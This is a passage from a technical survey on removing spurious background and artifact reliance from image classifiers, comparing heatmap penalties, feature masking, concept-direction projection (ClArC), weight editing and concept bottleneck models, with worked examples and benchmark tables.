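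CDEP, a 2020 variant by Rieger and colleagues, replaces the gradient with a contextual decomposition. This splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a chosen region and the part that comes from everything else, so training can penalise the background's share of the final score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that experts typically have to mark the regions for such methods.

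### Guidance by bounding boxes

Rao and colleagues compared four penalties using bounding boxes, which are cheaper to draw than pixel-by-pixel outlines of objects but include some background. Suppose a heatmap has four cells with the values 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The box covers the first two cells, but the object fills only the first.

| Penalty | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons | Sum of squared attribution outside the box | 0.26 |
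| L1 | Mean absolute difference between heatmap and box | 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy | Mean of −ln(attribution) inside the box | 0.80 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive attribution inside the box | −0.67 |

The L1 and cross-entropy penalties are lowest when attribution is high throughout the box, so they encourage attribution to the second cell, which is background. Cross-entropy also doesn't penalize the 0.5 attribution outside the box. The energy penalty depends only on the share of attribution inside the box, so the network can concentrate its attribution on the object.

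On the everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO, the energy penalty gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the share of attribution inside the boxes. Using boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, raised that share by up to 23 points and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.3 points. Enlarging the boxes by 50% made almost no difference. Models with better-placed heatmaps were generally less accurate, though. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the test photographs having the same kinds of surroundings as the training photographs, so the context was still useful.

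The more relevant test used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds where every training and validation image has the usual background. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy penalty and to 51.1% with L1. 56% is poor for a two-class task, but the training images included no waterbirds on land.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and penalising attribution on the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same few boxes can therefore steer a network towards either feature, which suggests the gains don't come only from extra regularisation.

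### Tuning vision transformers

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, applied the idea to networks that had already finished training. Their relevance map $R$ combines a vision transformer's gradients with its attention values. With $S$ for the object's mask and $\bar S$ for its inverse, the loss is

$$0.8\,\big[\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot \bar S,\, 0) + 0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1)\big] + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{conf}}$$

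where $\odot$ multiplies the two maps cell by cell and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term pushes relevance on the background towards zero. The second pushes relevance on the object towards one, because some networks relied on only a few of the object's pixels. Its weight is small so that the network can still favour the most useful parts of the object. The last term, $L_{\mathrm{conf}}$, raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. Without it, the heatmaps came to resemble the masks but accuracy collapsed.

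The fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Accuracy, averaged over several transformers, rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet. It rose by only 0.9 points on sketches and fell slightly on ImageNet. Sketches often have no background, so the small gain there is consistent with the tuned networks relying less on backgrounds. Masks from an automatic tool worked as well as masks made by people, and often better.

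Ross and colleagues' penalty did worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet in the same experiments. The comparison somewhat disadvantages it, because they designed it for use throughout training, and Chefer and colleagues could not get the older methods to work on some of the models.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the mask of the whole object with masks of its meaningful parts. A language model proposes concepts relevant to each class, and a vision-language model finds them in the image. Fine-tuning then aligns the relevance map with these regions and suppresses relevance on the background. The paper reports better robustness on five benchmarks for several vision transformers, and finds that concept masks work better than ordinary object masks. If that holds up, robustness depends on which parts of the object the network uses, as well as on keeping relevance off the background.

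### Penalising overlap with a second heatmap

The eX2L method needs no masks, but it does need a label for the spurious feature. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks at once. One predicts the class $y$, and the other predicts the spurious feature $a$, such as the background. The loss is

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda_a\,\ell(x, a) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\mathrm{Sim}(H_y, H_a)$$

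where $H_y$ and $H_a$ are the two networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps and Sim measures how alike they are. If the second network finds the background by looking at the water, the first has to pay for looking there too. The measures of similarity include cosine similarity and the negative mean absolute error (MAE), which compares the maps pixel by pixel.

| Worst-group accuracy in 2026 | ERM | Group DRO | eX2L, MAE | eX2L, cosine |
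|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| CelebA | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Coloured digits | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 64.3% |

Spawrious is a dataset of computer-generated dog pictures in which breeds are paired with different backgrounds at test time. eX2L's best result is its large gain on the hard version, but that gain comes from three runs, with standard deviations of 8.7 points when similarity is measured by MAE and 13.3 when it is measured by cosine. With another similarity measure, eX2L reached only 38.0%. With ConvNeXt, a stronger network, its lead over Group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

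The comparison with ERM is weak evidence about the effect of the heatmap penalty, because eX2L drew each group equally often during training and ERM did not. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, the MAE version of eX2L had a worst-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with balanced groups and 53.4% without. Medina and colleagues do not report ERM with balanced groups. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on their version of Waterbirds by balancing alone, so the penalty may add very little on Waterbirds. It also roughly doubles the training time.

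### The red-herring result

All these penalties are based on the assumption that correcting a heatmap corrects the classifier. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks with masks of the features that human experts had labelled as important, and used the masks only during training. They then compared how far training had moved attribution towards those features with how well the networks generalised to shifted data.

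Training with masks improved generalisation by an amount that depended on how severe the shift was. But how much the heatmaps were corrected did not correspond strongly to how much accuracy improved. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image. They question both using masks to train heatmaps and using heatmaps to explain predictions.

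This is a serious problem for attribution penalties, because a developer who sees the heatmap move from the lake to the bird can't conclude that the classifier will now recognise birds on land. The masks helped, but the heatmap is a poor measure of how much they helped.

This can happen with gradients when the network's score saturates. Suppose the score is $\tanh(10b)$, where $b$ is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The score depends only on the background, and swapping the background from water to land changes it from almost 1 to almost −1. Yet the gradient at both values of $b$ is less than one ten-millionth, because the curve is flat there. A penalty on the gradient would therefore be close to zero on every training image, and the network would still get every minority image wrong.

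A network can also give the right answer while its heatmap highlights the wrong region. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023), Li, Qiao and colleagues examined networks trained with Group DRO and IRM on wildlife photographs. Even when these networks correctly identified an animal at a new camera site, their heatmaps could highlight things like tree branches.

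Li and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. Their method, DRE, blends two photographs of the same animal from different sites and penalises the network if the heatmap of the blend differs from the blend of the two heatmaps. Heatmaps spread evenly over the whole picture would also avoid this penalty, so another loss term keeps them sparse. DRE reached 53.0% accuracy at unseen sites, compared with 46.1% for ERM, without using any human masks. This shows that a penalty on heatmaps can help, but not whether the improvement comes from where the heatmaps fall.

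### Masking features inside the network

A network can also learn which parts of an image to discard. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, add small modules to a convolutional network that output a mask of zeros and ones for its feature maps. The network classifies the image from what remains. No one tells the masks where the object is. They learn from the classification loss and, on the harder datasets, from a second term that limits their area:

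$$6\,(r - \tau)^2$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the map that a mask keeps. The target $\tau$ starts at 100% and falls during training to 35% or 25%.

The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny with and without AIM. "On bird" is the share of positive Grad-CAM attribution that falls on the bird. TravelingBirds is another bird dataset in which the backgrounds match the classes in training but not in testing. "Stage" is the earliest stage of the network at which AIM applies a mask.

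| Network | Waterbirds-100, worst group | On bird | Waterbirds, worst group | On bird | TravelingBirds, accuracy | On bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 39.6% | 57.2% | 81.6% | 68.3% | 59.5% | 74.4% |
| AIM, stage 1, keep 35% | 77.1% | 57.2% | 90.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| AIM, stage 1, keep 25% | 73.6% | 60.1% | 91.2% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| AIM, stage 2, keep 35% | 78.1% | 68.5% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
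| AIM, stage 2, keep 25% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 85.0% |

Alshami and colleagues emphasise that AIM improves both accuracy and heatmap placement, and in most rows it does. The second row fits the red-herring result better. In that row, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 rose by 37.5 points while the share of attribution on the bird stayed the same, and on the other two datasets accuracy rose while that share fell. On TravelingBirds, however, the two versions with the best-placed heatmaps are also the most accurate, so accuracy and heatmap placement are somewhat related.

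The result on Waterbirds-100 is surprising because the background always matches the bird, and nothing in the loss favours the bird over the background. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network limited to a few regions keeps those whose features generalise best. They add layers along with the masks, and these layers may account for some of the gain.

### Hiding the background from the start

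AIM masks features that the network has already computed, and the background may have influenced those features. In a deep layer, the vector at the bird's position depends on a large part of the image, including the water, so masking the other positions doesn't remove the water's influence on that vector.

*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Its method, iFAM, uses two vision transformers. The first takes the whole image and divides it into a chosen number of object parts plus background, and is trained using only class labels. The second classifies the image from the parts alone.

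iFAM hides a patch from the second transformer by changing the attention step, in which each patch takes a weighted average of information from the others. Suppose a bird patch has attention scores of 1 for each of two other bird patches and 2 for a water patch. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so most of the information comes from the water. iFAM adds minus infinity to the water's score, which makes the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It does this in every layer, so the hidden patches can't affect the result.

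The table compares masking at the input ("early") with masking after the network has computed its features ("late"). In the Waterbird200 test, networks learn 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and then classify the same birds against artificial backgrounds.

| Method (2025) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbird200, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, no mask | 95.8% | 68.4% |
| Late mask, true outline | 84.0% | 74.8% |
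| Late mask, eight learned parts | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Early mask, true outline | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| iFAM, eight learned parts | 97.0% | 86.2% |

On both datasets, early masking beats late masking by more than 13 points, even when both methods use the bird's true outline. This is strong evidence that background information leaks into deep features. Such leakage explains why a late-layer heatmap can highlight only the bird while the network still uses the background.

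We can learn little about iFAM from Waterbirds, because ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, already reaches 95.8%. Waterbird200 is more informative. Fine-tuning without a mask did worse there than leaving DINOv2 frozen (76.6%), and iFAM did almost 10 points better than either.

A learned mask can also select the wrong regions. On MetaShift, where the networks tell cats from dogs, iFAM had a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% with four parts but 78.8% with eight, because one of the eight covered indoor furnishings. Aniraj and colleagues deleted that part without retraining, which raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. They found it by removing each part in turn and measuring worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. They suggest that a user could also look at a few images to see what each part covers.

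Chest drains are a harder case. On X-rays without a drain, iFAM detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 65.9%, compared with 54.3% for a fine-tuned network without masks. Removing a part that often contained drains, along with patches that fitted their part poorly, raised the AUC to 69.0%. A network trained with expert outlines of the collapsed area reached 82.0%, so human masks still work much better than learned ones on this task.

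The background could also still influence the classification after it is hidden, because the first transformer processes the whole image and its choice of patches might carry information about the class. Aniraj and colleagues mention this risk for earlier methods that trained a selector and a classifier together.

### When the spurious feature is on the object

Masks can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. If a mask marks a celebrity's whole head as relevant, Ross and colleagues' penalty is zero there whether the network uses hair colour or gender. Hiding the rest of the picture doesn't help either, and Zawish and Davy's background masking even lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Nor can a mask separate a tumour from a purple stain that covers the whole pathology slide, because the tumour has the same stain as everything around it.

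Medina and colleagues ran into this problem with eX2L, because the networks for hair colour and gender both need to use the head, so penalising overlap also penalises using the right region. They argue that cosine similarity suits CelebA better than MAE because it tolerates partial overlap, whereas MAE penalises every shared pixel. However, the two differed by only 1.5 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and cosine similarity only tied with Group DRO.

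This account doesn't fully explain the result on coloured digits, where the MAE version beat Group DRO by 3.8 points even though colour and shape lie on the same strokes. The penalty must do something there besides separate the two features in space. When features overlap, a more direct approach is to penalise a direction in the representation, such as one for gender, instead of a region of the image.

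### Small perturbations still fool these networks

Training on explanations doesn't necessarily protect a network from adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues used small changes to the pixels to attack networks trained with four methods, including DRE and SGDrop. SGDrop hides the most important features during training so that the network learns to use others. On unaltered images from the three sources below, the networks were 76% to 84% accurate.

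| Accuracy under attack (2026) | LabelMe | SUN09 | Terra Incognita, site 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.2% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| DRE | 7.3% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| SGDrop | 6.6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| EGAT | 55.7% | 52.2% | 42.4% |

DRE and SGDrop were hardly better than ordinary training on these images. They helped on Caltech101, an easier set of photographs, where DRE raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 77.4%. Neither method uses human masks, so the experiment doesn't show how a network trained with the original penalty would perform.

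Chen and colleagues' own method, EGAT, combines a heatmap penalty with adversarial training, which may account for most of its advantage. The target heatmap is a greyscale copy of the image, so bright snow counts as more relevant than a dark animal standing in it.

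## Can an unwanted concept be removed from inside a classifier?

Features that share the same pixels, such as hair colour and gender, may still lie along different directions in the network's representation. If they do, a developer can remove one and keep the other. This can work well when the developer has identified the unwanted feature's direction accurately, but removing an inaccurate direction can also remove the feature the classifier should use.

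### Projecting out a direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of repairs that use a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the representation, to stand for the spurious feature. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which can correct a network without retraining it. It adds a step after one layer that replaces each representation $a$ with

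$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z = a + (v\cdot z - v\cdot a)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average representation of clean images, which lack the spurious feature. The step sets the representation's component along $v$ to that of the average clean image and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

Suppose the representation has two entries, the first for the core feature (bird) and the second for the spurious one (water). An image has the representation (0.6, 1.5), and the clean reference is (0.5, 0.2).

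| Direction removed | Image's position along it | Clean position | Corrected representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.56 | 0.46 | (−0.06, 0.62) |

Using the correct direction, (0, 1), lowers the water entry to its clean value without changing the bird entry. Using the misaligned direction destroys the core bird feature and still leaves much of the water.

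Removing a misaligned direction can also make the classifier mislabel images that never had the spurious feature. If the last layer directly follows the projection, the projection is equivalent to changing that layer's weights from $w$ to $w - (w\cdot v)v$ and adding a constant to the score. Suppose the weights are 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the water, and a positive score means "waterbird". Removing (0, 1) changes the weights to (1, 0), as intended. Removing (0.6, 0.8) changes them to (−0.08, 0.06) and adds 0.83, so almost every image gets a score near 0.83. The score of a clean landbird at (−1, 0.2) changes from −0.7, which is correct, to 0.92, so the classifier labels it a waterbird.

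The damage is so large because the removed direction is close to that of the classifier's weights. P-ClArC is safe only if the network encodes all other concepts perpendicular to $v$, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls a strong assumption.

The same paper proposes the opposite repair, Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC), which moves images to the average position of those with the artifact. One motivation is that adding an artifact is often easier than removing it. For example, an opaque watermark hides the pixels beneath it. Once every image has the artifact, it no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The later layers then need fine-tuning, because they would otherwise assign most images to the class that originally had the artifact.

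### Why covariance can give a better direction

The usual CAV is a linear classifier's weight vector. Training chooses those weights to separate images with the concept from images without it, which is a different goal from pointing from one set to the other. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative by Pahde and colleagues, the pattern CAV. With $t = 1$ for images that have the artifact and $t = 0$ for the rest, it is

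$$v \propto \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average representation with the artifact minus the average without it.

The two methods can give different directions when entries of the representation share noise. Suppose the first entry is $t + n$ and the second is $n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to the artifact, such as the picture's overall brightness. The artifact changes only the first entry, so its true direction is (1, 0). A linear classifier can detect the artifact perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise. Its weights are then (1, −1), at an angle of 45 degrees to the true direction. The second entry has zero covariance with $t$, so the pattern CAV is (1, 0), which matches the true direction.

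If P-ClArC removes the classifier's direction using a clean reference of zero, both entries become $n + t/2$. A later layer that adds the two entries recovers the whole artifact.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added an artifact to images and computed the cosine similarity between the average change this caused in the representation and each CAV, where 1 means the same direction. In a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the similarity was over 0.9 for pattern CAVs (which they call signal CAVs) and under 0.6 for CAVs from four kinds of regression or linear classifier.

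Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each CAV did not reveal this problem, because all the types of CAV highlighted the planted artifacts about equally well. A developer could therefore check a direction with a heatmap, see the timestamp highlighted, and still remove the wrong direction.

Pattern CAVs also have a weakness. Delzer and Bender explain that the images with and without the artifact must come from the same class, or the difference between their averages will include the core feature. The skewed Waterbirds training set shows this. If waterbirds and water backgrounds score +1, and landbirds and land backgrounds score −1, the group counts given earlier yield an average bird score of 0.70 on water and −0.97 on land. The difference between the two backgrounds' averages is then (1.67, 2), with the bird score first, or (0.64, 0.77) when scaled to length 1. This is almost exactly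 the misaligned direction in the projection example.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, fine-tunes the network instead of editing its representations. It adds a penalty on how much the output changes when the representation moves along the CAV:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [\,m\cdot \tilde f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

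$\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector $m$ has one entry per class and determines which class scores the penalty covers. Setting each entry to +1 or −1 at random for every image penalises all classes, and this worked better than setting every entry to 1. The layers before the CAV stay frozen, because training them could change the direction that represents the artifact.

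For a linear last layer with weights of 1 and 1.5, where the second weight is for water, the penalty along (0, 1) is 1.5² = 2.25. This penalty is zero only when the water weight is zero. With the misaligned direction (0.6, 0.8), weights of 0.8 and −0.6 would also have zero penalty. The classifier would then treat water as evidence against a waterbird, although the ordinary classification loss discourages this.

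Penalising a network's use of a feature for only one class is useful when the feature is spurious for that class but valid for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Timestamps resemble features that a network needs to recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes that depend on such features, whereas RR-ClArC preserved it when the penalty covered only the tench class.

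### What the ClArC methods achieved

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on three planted artifacts and one natural correlation. They brightened hand X-rays used to estimate age (Bone Age), hid a nearly invisible message in skin-lesion photographs (ISIC), and added the timestamps to ImageNet images. The natural correlation was in CelebA, where a network trained to recognise blond hair had learned to associate collared shirts with hair that isn't blond.

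Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact. RRR is Ross and colleagues' heatmap penalty. The classifier is EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network.

| Method (2023) | Bone Age | ISIC | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.2%; 44.3% | 84.2%; 62.9% | 73.9%; 53.2% | 96.6%; 58.3% |
| RRR | 78.4%; 49.6% | 83.1%; 68.7% | 73.9%; 59.1% | 95.4%; 75.6% |
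| P-ClArC | 65.2%; 35.1% | 19.7%; 29.6% | 74.1%; 54.6% | 96.8%; 55.0% |
| A-ClArC | 78.0%; 54.2% | 77.7%; 72.8% | 71.4%; 69.9% | 96.7%; 60.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 77.6%; 70.3% | 78.7%; 75.6% | 73.9%; 70.8% | 92.0%; 77.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact for all four datasets and all three networks tested, with one tie. It also corrected faults that cover the whole image, which the heatmap penalty can't do. On brightened X-rays, it raised accuracy by 26 points, compared with 5 for RRR. This is good evidence that a direction in the representation can capture a fault that has no specific location. The purple stain in pathology slides is the same kind of fault, although the paper did not test it.

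The advantage is much smaller on CelebA, the only dataset with a natural correlation, where RR-ClArC beat RRR by 0.6 to 2.0 points, depending on the network. A collar occupies a distinct part of the image, so a mask can isolate it. With EfficientNet, RR-ClArC was also 3.4 points worse than RRR on clean images.

P-ClArC's results varied widely across models and datasets. In VGG-16, it raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.4%, almost as high as RR-ClArC, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. But it lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean CelebA images from 93.7% to 56.6%, and EfficientNet's on clean skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. The researchers used pattern CAVs, so projection can greatly reduce accuracy even with the better direction.

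The planted faults were also unusually strong. For ImageNet, the researchers put timestamps on half the tench photographs, then added timestamps to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those images "tench". The test measures what happens when every image has the artifact, not worst-group accuracy, so the figures aren't comparable with those on Waterbirds.

RR-ClArC increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, while RRR increased it by about 73%. The ClArC methods need a sample of images labeled for whether the artifact is present, but they don't need masks. Unlike Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they don't need images from every group, but they do need at least one class that contains images both with and without the artifact. In the original experiments with planted artifacts, the artifact mostly appeared in one class, and the methods could estimate its direction by comparing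 images within that class. Waterbirds-100 has no class with both kinds of images, so the methods couldn't be used on it.

### Correcting only the affected images

Reactive ClArC applies the projection only to images that meet some condition, for example those in which a detector finds the artifact:

$$a' = a + r(x)\,(v\cdot z - v\cdot a)\,v$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the projection example, this would leave the clean landbird with its correct score of −0.7. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that ordinary P-ClArC harmed accuracy on clean images and that the reactive version did better on them.

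This limits the damage but does not correct the direction. The image at (0.6, 1.5) contains water, so a misaligned projection would still destroy its core feature. The idea also suits a tag or timestamp better than gender or background, because every image has some background. Delzer and Bender note that calling one of two such values "clean" is arbitrary.

### Editing a single weight

Since a projection before the last layer is equivalent to changing that layer's weights, a developer might edit the weights directly. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight per class, in four steps:

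1. Copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background.
2. Score each connection in that layer by how strongly it is tied to the spurious feature. The score multiplies the connection's total activation and total gradient on images with the feature, and favours connections whose activation is specific to few classes.
3. Find the same connection in the original network.
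4. Replace its weight $w_j$ with

$$r\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1-r)\,w_j$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of the class, and $r$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the edit. The expression in brackets makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one.

The full edit usually pushes the unwanted concept's weight well past zero, although the paper calls it "neutralization". Take weights of 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the water again. The water weight reaches zero at $r = 0.53$ and falls to −1.33 at $r = 1$, where land counts as evidence for a waterbird. A landbird on land, at (−1, −1), then scores 0.33, so the classifier labels it a waterbird. Hakemi and colleagues search for a suitable $r$, and treat a value as too large if average accuracy falls sharply or if a different group becomes the worst.

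| Worst-group accuracy (2025) | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Single-weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 62.1% | 66.0% | 72.8% | 78.3% |

These results are impressive for such a small change, but the lead over DFR on Waterbirds is too small to mean much, and on CelebA the edit did worse. Hakemi and colleagues suggest that CelebA's features are more entangled, so one connection can't isolate gender. They saw the same problem in a network that sorted digits into odd and even. They could make it fail on most digits one at a time, but not on 3, perhaps because 3 shares its features with 8.

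The paper claims that the method requires no group annotations, which is true only in a narrow sense. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained the copy on pictures of water and land and used outlines of the birds. For CelebA, they used gender labels on 202,599 images, more than the training set contains. Combined with hair colour, these labels identify each image's group. The search for $r$ also requires knowing the accuracy on each group. The method could save labelling effort when a separate set of background pictures is available, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

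### Editing a layer with cleaned images

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images instead of a concept label. Each pair contains an image with an artifact and the same image with the artifact removed. The method edits one layer so that it responds to the first image as it already responds to the second.

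If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $k^*$ is the layer's input from the image with the artifact, the update is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

$\Lambda$ is a vector chosen to produce the desired output, and $C$ records which input features are common in the layer's ordinary inputs. The edit changes the output for any other input $k$ by $\Lambda$ times $k^\top C^{-1}k^*$, so it has little effect on common features. For example, suppose the two features are a bird and a logo, $k^*$ is (1, 1), and $C$ has 100 for the bird and 1 for the logo on its diagonal. The output then changes by $0.01\Lambda$ for an image with only a bird, (1, 0), and by $1.01\Lambda$ for the image with both.

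To choose a layer, the method applies integrated gradients along the path from the image with the artifact to the clean one, and selects the layer where the attribution and the direction of the edit are jointly largest. It repeats this choice as the network changes. When the researchers also edited each layer separately, they found that the method had picked the best layer for 80% of the ResNet-18 models, but for only one of two EfficientNets. The best layer varied between datasets, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that shortcuts damage the whole network.

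A realistic test used skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions. The researchers covered the patches in ten photographs with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The original network was right on 87.5% of benign images with patches and 61.5% of those without. The edited network was right on 62.5% and 61.0%. It had almost stopped using the patches, but it was no better at recognising benign lesions without patches.

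On Waterbirds, editing with ten cleaned images raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 62.9% to 69.2%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%. Editing only a fixed layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.8%. Yang and colleagues' Group DRO baseline reached 63.6%, but Group DRO usually reaches about 90% on this dataset, so the comparison is uninformative. The edit used only ten images, but its 69.2% is far below the 88.0% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained by balancing the groups.

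The same paper gives further evidence against unconditional projection, from a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a logo added to half the training images of one class. Applying P-ClArC with 20 cleaned images reduced accuracy on clean images of that class from 94.4% to 16.9%. The gap between images with and without the logo nearly disappeared, but only because the network now misclassified most images of both kinds. Accuracy over all ten classes was still 88.3%, so it doesn't show most of this damage.

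### Classifiers built from named concepts

A different approach is to design the classifier so that a person can find a concept and strike it out. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, from 2020, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues made a network predict a list of named concepts first and the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For birds, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. The two parts can be trained separately, or together with a loss that adds the concept errors to the label error. Both methods require concept labels, which take much more work than one background label per image, but an expert can then correct a wrong concept prediction and see the label change. Setting a concept's weights in $f$ to zero deletes that concept.

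Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design under the background shift in TravelingBirds. The bottleneck models misclassified about half of the test birds, while an ordinary network misclassified more than 60%. One likely reason is that many species share attributes such as black wings. Black wings therefore appear against many backgrounds, so the background predicts wing colour poorly. The error was still high, which suggests that the background also affected the concept predictions.

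The list of concepts in this test contained only properties of birds, so nothing was deleted. The gain came from the extra labels and from forcing the classifier to base its decision only on the labelled concepts.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, converts an existing network into a concept bottleneck model and tests concept deletion. The method computes a concept activation vector (CAV) for each concept, measures how far an image's representation extends along each CAV, and fits a sparse linear classifier to those measurements. The training images need no concept labels, because the concept examples can come from another dataset, or a model such as CLIP can produce the vectors from words.

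The researchers trained classifiers on photographs with a planted correlation, such as beds always appearing with dogs, and tested them on photographs where the correlation no longer held. Deleting the spurious concept's weight and rescaling the remaining weights raised average accuracy from about 66% to about 75%. Fine-tuning on images from the shifted distribution raised it to about 86%. Deleting a concept can therefore improve accuracy under shift without any images from the new distribution, but in this test it raised accuracy less than half as much as fine-tuning did, and the researchers already knew which concept to delete.

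### Sparse last layers

Named concepts may leave out something the network uses. Wong, Santurkar and Madry, in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, from 2021, instead keep the network's own features and make the last layer use few of them. They refit that layer with an elastic-net penalty:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac1n\sum_i \ell(Wh_i+b,\,y_i) + \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\|W\|_1\Big)$$

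As in DFR, the last term pushes weights to exactly zero. An ordinary ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features for every class. The sparse version can classify ImageNet photographs with a few dozen per class, few enough for a person to inspect, with a modest loss of accuracy. The paper shows that having fewer features helps people understand the network's mistakes and notice spurious correlations, but this does not establish that deleting the suspicious features makes the network more robust.

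Sparsity could even make deletion less useful. In the earlier linear model, the core feature has size 1, the background has size 3 and there are no minority images. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives the core feature a weight of 0.1 and the background a weight of 0.3. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights gives them 0 and 0.33, because the background produces more output per unit of weight. Deleting the background from this second solution would leave a classifier that uses neither feature. The last layer would then have to be refitted on features that still include the core one.

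The closest evidence comes from Neuhaus and colleagues' SpuFix, which barely helped an ordinary ConvNeXt. SpuFix's components were not designed to be sparse, so a sparse layer might work better.

### Information leaks through the concepts

Deleting a concept by name removes its influence only if no other concept carries the same information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept predictions can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. In one test, a classifier did better than chance using predictions of concepts that should have been useless for the task.

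Leakage is possible because concept predictions are usually numbers on a continuous scale. Suppose a bottleneck has scores for "webbed feet" and "flat bill". Both equal 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, except that the webbed feet score is 0.05 higher when there is water in the picture. Subtracting the bill score from the feet score and multiplying by 20 gives 1 for water and 0 for land. A linear layer can do this with weights of 20 and −20, so it can still detect water after an auditor has deleted a concept called "water". The auditor would have no reason to suspect either remaining concept from its name.

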